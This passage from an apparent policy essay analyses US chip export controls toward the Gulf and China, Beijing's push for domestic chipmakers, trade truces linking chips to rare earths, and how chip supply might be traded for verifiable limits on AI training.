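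An expiry date makes supply easier to withdraw, because Washington can end it by doing nothing. But the rule does not specify what becoming an American company involves, so G42 and Core42 cannot be sure how to keep their access. An agreement on AI limits could use expiry dates more fairly by promising renewal after each successful inspection.

Gulf buyers also risk American policy changing for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In November 2026 Trump threatened to tax American companies that built data centres overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026). Such a threat lowers *q* in the worked exchange, even for a buyer that has kept every promise.

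For verification, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended regular reports on where the chips were, American permission before any resale, and limits on Chinese customers who wanted to train advanced models remotely. They expected the governments to keep many of the actual terms secret. Freifeld, EnterpriseAM and The Wall Street Journal report no terms that limit the size or capability of the models a Gulf buyer may train. G42 changed its investors, suppliers and partners to get chips, a much smaller sacrifice than a cap on training would be for a leading Chinese developer.

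## Whether Beijing would accept dependence on foreign chips

Unlike the United Arab Emirates, China has its own AI chipmakers to protect. Its government kept most of the approved H200s out of the country in 2026, while its largest AI companies tried to buy more chips than Nvidia could deliver. Beijing would have to accept the limits on AI, and it may value the chips much less than the companies that would receive them do.

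### Why the state and the companies value chips differently

A company such as ByteDance needs compute now because its rivals are already training models. Nvidia's chips are faster than Chinese ones, and developers find its software far easier to use and maintain than Huawei's, according to Rhodium Group's July 2025 research note *Back to the Future*. If Washington later stops sales, ByteDance keeps the chips it has, and its Chinese competitors also lose their supply.

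The government has to consider how the whole country would fare after a cutoff. If Chinese developers had spent years writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei would have had fewer customers, less revenue and less practice. Rhodium Group describes Beijing's core principle as never leaving China's security and economy at the mercy of its main adversary. Deccan Herald's *China tech self-reliance* traces the self-reliance policy to a fear that China cannot "obtain, buy, or beg for" core technologies.

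American officials have done little to calm that fear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that H20 sales should get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". Washington had stopped those sales in April 2025 and promised to allow them again three months later, so Beijing had just seen how suddenly supply could end.

A short calculation shows how these worries reduce the value of an offer that runs for several years. Let *G* be the number of foreign accelerators on offer each year and *p* the chance that the sender has ended supply by the year in question. Let *D* be the number of accelerators that Chinese factories fail to make that year because imports took their customers. If all the accelerators are equally fast, then

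expected gain to the state = (1 − *p*)*G* − *D*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *G* is 500,000, *p* is 30% and *D* is 200,000. The state expects to gain 350,000 − 200,000 = 150,000 accelerators, less than a third of the number offered. A company that ignores the damage to Chinese chipmakers values the same offer at 350,000. If it can take delivery this month, before any cutoff, it values the offer at nearly the full 500,000.

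At these figures, China has no expected gain once *p* reaches 60%. It may refuse at a much lower *p*, because a cutoff would leave it with 200,000 fewer new accelerators a year than if it had never accepted the offer. A cutoff is also most likely during a serious dispute with the United States, when China would need the chips most. For Beijing to accept an AI agreement, the expected gain must also outweigh whatever it gives up by accepting the limit.

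The weak point in the case for refusal is *D*. Epoch AI found that a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output, and if Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 doesn't replace a Huawei sale this year. The damage would come later, as developers adapted less software to Chinese chips and investors funded fewer factories. The size of that damage is disputed, but this reasoning suggests that Beijing should be more willing to accept foreign chips for a short time, or for work that Chinese chips do badly, than to rely on them permanently.

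### Money and plans for Chinese chipmakers

Beijing set up its national "Big Fund" to help China make 40% of its own chips in 2020 and 70% in 2025 (DIGITIMES, *China's Big Fund*, 2026). State money now also reaches chipmakers through many smaller funds that buy shares in them. China Life, the country's largest insurer, is putting 4.999 billion yuan (about $700 million) into an eight-year chip fund of 5 billion yuan (Li, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*, 2026). A Shanghai chip fund set up in 2025 has grown to 6 billion yuan (City News Service, *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*).

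The same article uses the memory maker CXMT to show what patient investment can achieve. The city of Hefei put an initial 10 million yuan into the start-up in 2016, when it had no products or customers, and it raised $8.6 billion when it listed in Shanghai in the summer of 2026. CXMT matters a great deal to any plan for independence because memory is the AI chip component for which Huawei relies most on stocks of foreign parts.

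In June 2026 CXMT also led a group that set up a chip research fund of 3.91 billion yuan. *Chinese chip firms launch $577M fund to boost tech race* (Avcioglu, 2026) lists an Alibaba-linked company among the investors, with 10.2% of the fund. Alibaba is one of the keenest buyers of American chips, so at least some companies are themselves hedging against a cutoff.

Beijing may increase its support for chipmakers. *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025) reports that Beijing was considering incentives of up to $70 billion for them, four days after Trump said he would allow H200 sales.

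China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 gives its domestic chip industry a political mandate. The draft promised "extraordinary measures" for semiconductors and to raise research spending by at least 7% a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China seeks to enhance rare earth advantages, take 'extraordinary measures' to achieve*. *Beijing puts AI, tech investments first in five-year plan* (Chu, Chen and Baptista, 2026) reports that the plan also enlists state-owned companies to create demand for Chinese chips.

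In September 2026 the industry ministry and the state planning commission published a more detailed plan for electronics manufacturing. An industry ministry official told Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) that the plan aims for an "independent and controllable industrial base". Chips come first among its priorities for strengthening that base. Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan to build resilient* says the chip priorities cover everything from design software to chipmaking machines, and that the plan calls for "solving choke points". The plan's headline figure of 30 trillion yuan is a revenue target for the whole electronics industry, not a budget for chips.

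Customers may matter more to Chinese chipmakers than any single fund. ByteDance alone planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Beijing allowed it, according to *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a summary of earlier press reports by the Russian trade site ServerNews. That is 20 times the size of the China Life fund. Beijing has a strong reason to interfere in what companies buy if it can move even part of such a budget to Huawei.

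### How Beijing discourages foreign purchases

Beijing has mostly used indirect pressure. In 2024 the planning commission introduced energy-efficiency rules for data centres that technically ruled out the H20. Rhodium Group thinks such rules show which way the government means to push the market, even if nobody enforces them. Companies still ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, according to The Hans India's *Nvidia H20 Chips*.

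Beijing's pressure became more direct after Washington again cleared the H20 for sale to China in July 2025. Chinese authorities objected to the chip on security grounds, and by late August Nvidia had reportedly stopped making it. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip* (2025) calls the Chinese measure a ban, though it cites no published rule.

The H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, was harder for Beijing to refuse. When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, Chinese officials held emergency meetings. They considered making companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). They also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what they would use them for,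 according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

State funding gives Beijing another way to steer chip purchases. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, cites reports that China would exclude the approved American chips from its subsidy programmes. For a data centre that depended on those subsidies, losing them would add to the cost of buying an H200.

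By July 2026 Beijing had decided to ration Nvidia's H200 chips. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers to train models, but should favor Chinese processors for inference (running finished models for users). CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

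This division of labour fits the calculation above. Chinese chips perform worst at training, so importing chips for training brings the largest gain and does the least damage to Chinese chipmakers. But this division is awkward for an AI agreement, because most proposed agreements would limit training. Beijing also most wants its own companies to supply the inference-only groups of chips, which inspectors could check most easily.

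### What happened to the H200

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s". The Straits Times reported that he attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought the country was "probably many years behind". If Chinese companies weren't ordering the H200s, the chips would be a poor inducement for anyone in China.

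The licensing records suggest otherwise. The day before Bessent spoke, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies. By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, including AMD's competitor to Nvidia's H200. Of the approved chips, WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* lists 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Alibaba had sought about 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants despite Pentagon*.

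Sellers may ask for permission to ship more than they expect to sell, so 3.4 million isn't a count of firm orders. Still, by December 2025 Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, about three times what Nvidia had in stock.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the ten or so approved buyers had received no chips by May, and that in July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October.

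Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* points out that Hopper includes other chips besides the H200. Nvidia did not break down the $2.4 billion Hopper figure by chip. At the planned price of about $27,000 each, that sum would buy at most about 89,000 H200s.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | 3.4 million |
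| Washington approved by May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Stored in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Beijing's reported ceiling in July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that $2.4 billion would buy | up to 89,000 |

The clearest sign that Beijing is apparently willing to forgo compute rather than become more dependent on foreign chips is the stock of H200s in Hong Kong. CNA reports that about 600,000 were waiting there because Beijing had not approved large imports, while several major internet companies had each received only about 10,000. By ChinaTalk's count, the chips in Hong Kong would increase China's total compute by about a fifth.

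The estimate of the stock's size is uncertain because it comes from two unnamed people. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China that quarter. Either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of them as sales to China, or the count is too high. But Beijing's reported ceiling doesn't depend on that count, and it is less than a quarter of what Washington had approved.

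Washington also slowed the trade. Nvidia said licensing took more than half a year and came with strict conditions and limited volumes. One condition, according to Financial Express, capped shipments to China at half of what American customers received.

Nvidia's decision to stop shipping AI chips to China is even weaker evidence of what Beijing wants. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the decision on 17 November without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia was then under investigation over chips that may have reached China illegally, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. Bessent expected the US to keep allowing H200 sales, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*, so Nvidia may have stopped to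 protect itself.

### How badly the companies want chips

Prices on the unofficial market give a better idea of demand than deliveries do. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

Chinese companies also rushed to buy weaker chips that American rules allowed. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a card for powerful desktop computers, at a total list price of over $35 billion. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that Chinese orders totaled more than 6 million, while Nvidia could make at most 3 million worldwide in 2027. One source said buyers might get only 5%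 to 10% of what they had requested. Companies that expect such cuts have a reason to order more than they need, so these figures probably exaggerate demand too, but they still suggest that Chinese companies want the chips.

The history of this card suggests that a buyer might also refuse an offer because it expects a better one. In 2025 the same companies had shown little interest in a similar Nvidia product, the RTX 6000D, because they thought it was too expensive for what it could do and hoped that Washington would soon allow something better. When that hope faded, they ordered millions of the equivalent card.

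Beijing could be holding out in the same way. Rhodium Group notes that if Washington relaxes its controls whenever Chinese chips improve, then supporting Chinese chipmakers also helps China get better American chips. Refusing the H200 could therefore be partly a tactic to get Blackwell chips or looser controls on equipment. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, took the refusal at face value in December 2025 and said that China wanted "semiconductor independence". Either motive would lead China to behave in much the same way while chips sit in Hong Kong, but its response to an offer of something better than the H200 would help to tell them apart.

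### Which offers might still attract Beijing

During trade talks in August 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax controls that it said were preventing Chinese companies from making their own AI chips. An insider told the Financial Times that "relaxing these controls would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC," as quoted in Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Beijing's main objection to the H200 is that it takes customers from Chinese chipmakers. That objection doesn't apply to memory and chipmaking equipment, which help those companies. For these goods, *D* in the calculation above is negative, so it adds to the value of the offer.

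Beijing would especially welcome high-bandwidth memory once Huawei's foreign stockpile runs out. If Washington allowed China to buy enough memory for 500,000 Ascend 910Cs a year (an invented figure), those chips would add 385,000 H100-equivalents, at 77% of an H100's speed each. Washington could supply the same compute by allowing the sale of 385,000 H200s, but then Nvidia would earn the money and Chinese developers would go on using its software. If it allowed memory sales instead, Huawei would get the revenue, the customers and the experience. Memory is also scarce worldwide, so some of what Huawei bought would otherwise have gone into American chips.

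Chipmaking equipment would be worth even more to Beijing, and supplying it would weaken the sender's position longest. An analyst quoted by Global Times named lithography machines, design software and high-end materials as the weakest points in China's chip industry. Rhodium Group calls the equipment controls "foundational", meaning they are intended to hold back Chinese chipmaking. It contrasts them with controls that Washington imposes mainly to trade away, such as the brief restrictions on design software in 2025.

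Washington might treat chipmaking equipment differently from finished chips because selling equipment would weaken its means of enforcing China's promise. In the earlier example, the sender had leverage of 6 million H100-equivalents a year. If new machines raised the target's best alternative from 4 million to 6 million, leverage would fall to 4 million and stay there even if the sender later stopped selling machines. Sales of finished chips don't directly raise the alternative in this way.

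A temporary supply of finished chips might suit Beijing better than a permanent one. It would relieve the current shortage while Chinese factories expanded, and if the end date were announced, investors would know that Huawei would get its customers back. The rationed H200 purchases for training already look like a small version of this arrangement.

Washington has the most leverage while China is short of chips, but supplying them eases the shortage and reduces that leverage. China would probably also want its obligations to end when the deliveries do. If supply lasted two years and the limit on AI lasted ten, Washington would have no deliveries left to withhold during the last eight, and by then China might not need American chips. A two-year limit would be easier to enforce but would secure much less.

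Rented compute may be the exception to Beijing's dislike of dependence. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies used foreign data centres for more than a third of China's compute, so Beijing had evidently tolerated a great deal of this dependence. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts over US*. Washington could offer to restore that access with little lasting loss of leverage. But the rule has shown Beijing how easily Washington can withdraw access, and Beijing, which refused the H200 for fear of a cutoff, has more reason to fear one with rented compute.

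## Trading chip access for concessions outside AI

Since 2025 Washington has repeatedly loosened chip controls on China and received rare earths, calmer trade relations or money in return. Political scientists call this issue linkage, which means making agreement on one subject depend on concessions in another. These deals matter to an AI agreement because Beijing can compare whatever Washington asks for in exchange for chips with what China gave in earlier deals.

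### When linking two subjects helps

Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett gave the standard explanation for linking issues in negotiations in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). An agreement can benefit two countries in total but leave one worse off. Governments rarely pay each other cash to make up the loss, but a second agreement that mostly benefits the losing country can compensate for it.

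The payoffs in this table are invented:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Washington allows chip sales | −3 | +5 |
| Beijing lifts a ban on mineral exports | +6 | −2 |
| Both | +3 | +3 |
| Both, if the chip sales anger Congress | −1 | +3 |

Neither government would take its step alone, but the two steps together leave both better off, because each government receives something it values more than what it gives up. But James Sebenius showed in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding a subject can also destroy a deal. In the last row, the chip sales provoke members of Congress who had no objection to a minerals deal, and the political harm, valued at 4, turns Washington's gain into a loss.

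Linkage can also win new supporters for a deal. Christina Davis, in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), studied American efforts to open farm markets in Japan and Europe. She found that the markets were more likely to open when formal negotiations tied farm goods to industrial goods, and she argues that this was because industrial exporters then had a reason to lobby against the farmers.

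Linking the two subjects also risks letting a quarrel over one wreck agreement on the other. Suppose exchanging chips for minerals is worth 3 to each country, and a hotline for AI emergencies is worth another 2. If there is a 40% chance that a trade quarrel will end the exchange, keeping the two agreements separate gives each country 0.6 × 3 + 2 = 3.8 on average. If they are in one package, the quarrel would end both, and the average falls to 0.6 × 5 = 3.

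A larger package may also make both countries more careful, since they have more to lose. If that cut the chance of a breakdown to 20%, the package would be worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, slightly more than keeping the two separate. Still, the governments have little reason to risk a hotline they both already want by including it in a package. They may have to take that risk with a cap on AI training, which China would probably refuse unless it got something in return.

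Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) examines European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, including those that failed, and finds that offers of trade concessions substantially raised the chance of agreement. Those governments were looking for allies, however, so the result may not apply to negotiations between rivals.

### Design software and the H20

The United States and China were using chips and minerals against each other before Trump returned to office. In December 2024, the Biden administration tightened its controls on chip technology and equipment, and China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says observers widely saw the ban as retaliation. China has its own chokepoint in gallium, which chipmakers and weapons makers both need. It produced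 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to US government estimates quoted by Hindustan Times.

In April 2025, as Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare earths and for magnets made from them, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. The same month, Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. A deal in Geneva in May was supposed to end this escalation, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) announced that China would reduce its tariffs and end its retaliation. American officials soon accused China of holding back rare earths, and in late May BIS began requiring licences for chip design software from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens.

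The two sides settled the matter in London in June. China promised to approve the rare-earth exports that Washington thought it had already secured in Geneva, and in early July Washington withdrew the software restrictions it had imposed in May.

Washington also agreed in July to let H20 sales to China resume. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC that this was part of the trade deal over magnets, through which the US received rare earths from China. In August, Trump disclosed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales, and said he had first asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang for 20%. The Chinese government then discouraged purchases of the H20.

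### The truce of November 2025

On 29 September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm they owned at least half of. Ten days later, China announced much broader controls on rare earths. A foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export a product made outside China if Chinese materials made up more than 0.1% of it, or if its maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. These rules closely resembled the *de minimis* and foreign direct product rules that let Washington control chips made in Taiwan.

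Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to:

- suspend the October controls;
- issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers;
- stop shipping certain chemicals used to make fentanyl to North America;
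- buy at least 25 million tons of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028;
- end its investigations of American chip companies.

In return, Washington cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and kept a further increase on hold. It also suspended an export control, the Affiliates Rule, for a year through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

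China gave up less than the White House claimed when it described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of the controls that China had imposed since 2023. The April 2025 licensing rules stayed in force, according to Antena 3. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA a year later that China still prohibited mineral exports to American military users.

The software restrictions and the Affiliates Rule each lasted only about six weeks before Washington traded them away. A government gives up little by lifting a new restriction, because doing so only returns it to where it was before. The target can also make concessions this way. China's October controls were less than a month old when Xi offered to suspend them.

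### The H200 for a share of the revenue

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. He wrote that he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively, but neither government announced a Chinese concession. The US government arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips entered the United States for testing, on their way from Taiwan to China.

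The January 2026 rule also required applicants to name the remote users of the chips who were in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies were (Federal Register, 2026). BIS set no limit on what those users could train, though it could have added one to the conditions it was already attaching to each sale.

The H200 decision may still have been part of an exchange. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of China specialists, sees the easing of H200 controls and China's suspension of its mineral controls as part of the same effort to reduce tension. On that view, Washington eased the chip controls partly to keep minerals flowing. But the suspension was already in place when Trump announced the H200 decision, so it is hard to tell what more he got in return.

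### The Beijing and Washington summits

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced Chinese commitments to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, and to address American concerns about rare earth shortages, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The list of results mentions neither AI nor chips.

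The two leaders also set up a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* interprets this phrase as keeping advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls out of the bargaining. The status of rare earths is less clear, because the White House included them in its account of the results and China's main account did not name them.

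About two weeks after the summit, BIS confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the requirement dated from 2023, but that the Trump administration's retreat from the AI diffusion rule had left it in doubt. China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*), but the truce continued.

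When Xi visited Washington in September, the United States and China set up what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists these alongside better tariff terms for $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

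The September package put several subjects in one announcement, but its published terms did not make the AI channel depend on the coal or the tariffs. Bessent had also kept export controls out of the talks that prepared the package. Either country could drop one part without automatically losing the others.

### The remote-access rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, while it negotiated a longer trade deal with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A week later, BIS released its rule on remote access. Washington was not offering to trade anything for the rule. Bessent had pressed for such action for months, and Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*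 reports that Trump's courtship of Xi had slowed it.

China's Commerce Ministry responded that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Beijing treated a chip control as a breach of the trade truce, although the published American terms did not forbid new controls. The dispute looked likely to spread to other issues, as Sebenius's kind of analysis warns, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* predicted that it would affect the AI dialogue as well.

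It did surprisingly little damage at the Shenzhen summit three days later. CNA reports that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips. Bessent announced the understanding that humans would remain involved in major military operations. Trump said a day later that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

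On 24 November, China also extended its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban, to 27 January. It could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse. Hindustan Times reports that a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed shortly afterwards to buy 50 Boeing jets. Washington announced no concession in return for either step. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was separating the chip dispute from the truce while keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move went further.

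The two sides had still not settled the larger trade dispute. VOA reports that on 25 November the US announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, and that China reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Whether chips bought any limit on AI

| What Washington relaxed | When | What it received |
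|---|---|---|
| Design-software restrictions | July 2025 | Rare-earth exports |
| H20 restrictions | July 2025 | Rare-earth exports, then a promised 15% of revenue |
| Affiliates Rule | November 2025 | Suspension of China's October controls, with other trade terms |
| H200 restrictions | January 2026 | 25% of revenue |

Neither the United States nor China has published a commitment that traded a chip concession for a limit on AI. Their conduct since then suggests that they didn't make one secretly either. Chinese developers went on training larger models, and American officials never accused China of breaking a promise to stop.

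The understanding on military AI comes closest to being a limit, and there are no reports that chip access was traded for it. The United States had just tightened its chip export controls, so if China hoped for a reward, it received none in advance. China may have agreed only because it wanted the same safeguard for its own forces.

The promise is also vague. Bessent described it as a rule for major military actions, whereas Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's official news agency on a broader aim of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither country has explained how the understanding will work in practice. The promise does not show what Beijing would want in return for accepting a limit that inspectors could check.

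US officials told the Los Angeles Times that export controls are not up for negotiation in talks with China. That seems inconsistent with 2025, when Washington negotiated over design software, the H20 and the Affiliates Rule. The officials may have meant only the AI talks, which would make the claim more consistent with the record. But this gives Beijing odd incentives, because it has won looser chip controls by withholding minerals, while Washington refuses to discuss those controls in the AI talks.

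Minerals are also easier to trade for chips than limits on AI are. Customs officers can count shipments, and either country can stop its own exports if the other cheats. China's rare-earth exports rose 75% from September to October 2025, according to Antena 3, so buyers could see within weeks that supply was recovering. An inspector would need access to a data centre, and might need months, to establish that no forbidden training run had taken place there.

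The truce is somewhat encouraging for a later AI agreement. The two governments kept most of a complicated exchange going for more than a year despite a serious dispute over chips. They relied largely on short suspensions that each could decline to renew, much like the lots of chips that a sender would release after each inspection.

### The price Beijing has already paid

Once Washington trades a chip concession for minerals, it can no longer trade that concession for AI limits. If China can get the same chips either way, it will offer minerals rather than AI limits. China gives up little by suspending a mineral export ban and can reimpose it at the next deadline, whereas a developer that skips a year of large training runs cannot easily recover the time.

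In the invented payoffs, China valued the chips at 5 and gave up 2 by lifting its ban on minerals, for a gain of 3. If accepting a cap on training meant giving up 4, China would still gain from trading the cap for chips, but only by 1. Washington would have to refuse the minerals deal to make the AI deal attractive, and American manufacturers would then go without minerals while diplomats negotiated over AI.

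The trade deals also have stronger political support in the United States than an exchange of chips for AI limits would. Farmers, Boeing and manufacturers that need magnets gain when Washington makes concessions in return for Chinese purchases or supplies. Nvidia would welcome the chip sales, but it has already won permission for some sales without any AI limits in return. American AI developers might well oppose the exchange, because their Chinese rivals would get more compute and Beijing would probably demand limits on American models too.

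Opponents of chip sales are already organised. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, and the House had passed its own bill on remote access in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that this left Trump less room to deliver what he promised. A stricter AI limit might change some votes in Congress, but Beijing would be less likely to accept it.

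### What allies see

A deal that trades chips for limits on AI needs the cooperation of the countries that make chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Washington has asked them to give up sales to China for security reasons, so they have reason to object if it then loosens its own controls in exchange for soybean orders and a share of Nvidia's revenue. Beijing's general licences of November 2025 eased its rare earth restrictions for American users and their suppliers. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* notes that a year later it was unclear whether Japan would get similar relief.

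The truce also covered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products. After the Dutch government took control of it in the autumn of 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories. The White House listed Beijing's promise to let those exports resume among China's concessions to the United States. European carmakers benefited, but the Dutch government could see that Washington and Beijing were settling a matter that concerned the Netherlands.

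Allies also bear part of the burden when Washington tightens controls. BOL News reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule, but it does not name the companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even though Trump signed a trade agreement with Thailand within days of the rule's release.

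Allied governments would probably find an AI agreement more attractive than the earlier deals, because a verified limit on dangerous AI would protect them too. The United States would be more likely to get their help if it consulted them before offering China anything and shared the inspection results with them.

### How expected reversals change an offer

American chip policy has changed direction too often for Beijing to treat any promise as settled. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the November rule on domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but some Americans explain the rule similarly. VOA reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the scandal over Huang drove it. A government that expects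 to lose its chip supply because of an American scandal has less reason to keep a promise about AI.

Hindustan Times reported that by 24 November, Huang was returning as Nvidia's chief executive after Trump had lobbied for him. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told Bloomberg that the Chinese would see this as proof that Trump believes in selling them technology. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was waiting patiently for the US to decide what it wanted.

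Waiting makes sense for China if the chips will become available anyway. Trump told Fox News in November that Washington could allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Suppose Washington offered China 100,000 Blackwell accelerators a quarter for five years, or 2 million in all, in return for a limit on AI. If Beijing expected to be able to buy the same number freely after two and a half years, accepting the limit would gain it only the 1 million chips supplied before then. If it put the chance of free sales at 60%, the expected gain would be 1.4 million.

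Early delivery would still have some value, since a Blackwell chip is more useful in 2027 than in 2030. But Trump's remark reduced the offer's value before anyone had made it. According to KJZZ, he said the next day that he would also accept selling China no chips, so Chinese officials cannot be confident of either outcome. In any case, a five-year supply agreement would outlast his presidency.

Washington could protect the value of its AI offer by reserving some kinds of chip access for an AI agreement. Blackwell chips, high-bandwidth memory and large-scale remote access are the obvious candidates, because China has not yet won looser controls on any of them through trade concessions. Remote access is the most urgent, because Chinese companies had come to rely on it and the November rule's 90-day window for data centres to obtain licences closes in mid-February 2027, soon after the trade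 truce expires. If Trump relaxes the rule in Miami in exchange for concessions on minerals or tariffs, China will regain its rented compute without accepting any limit on how it is used.

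## What sanctions research finds about threats and imposed cutoffs

An agreement that rewards China with chips also needs a penalty for breaking the limit, and the obvious one is to stop supplying them. Political scientists have compared hundreds of economic sanctions to see how often they change a government's conduct. For a long time they looked mainly at imposed sanctions, most of which failed. These studies missed many of the successes, because a country whose threat works doesn't need to impose the sanction.

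### Why successful threats go missing

In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, a sender threatens to cut off supply unless the target changes its conduct. Sixty targets would lose more from the cutoff than they would gain by defying the sender, and 40 would lose less. In each dispute, both governments know which is true, and the target believes the threat. The 60 give in at once. The other 40 hold out, and the sender imposes 40 cutoffs, all of which fail. A researcher who studied only imposed cutoffs would report a success rate of zero, although the threats had worked 60 times.

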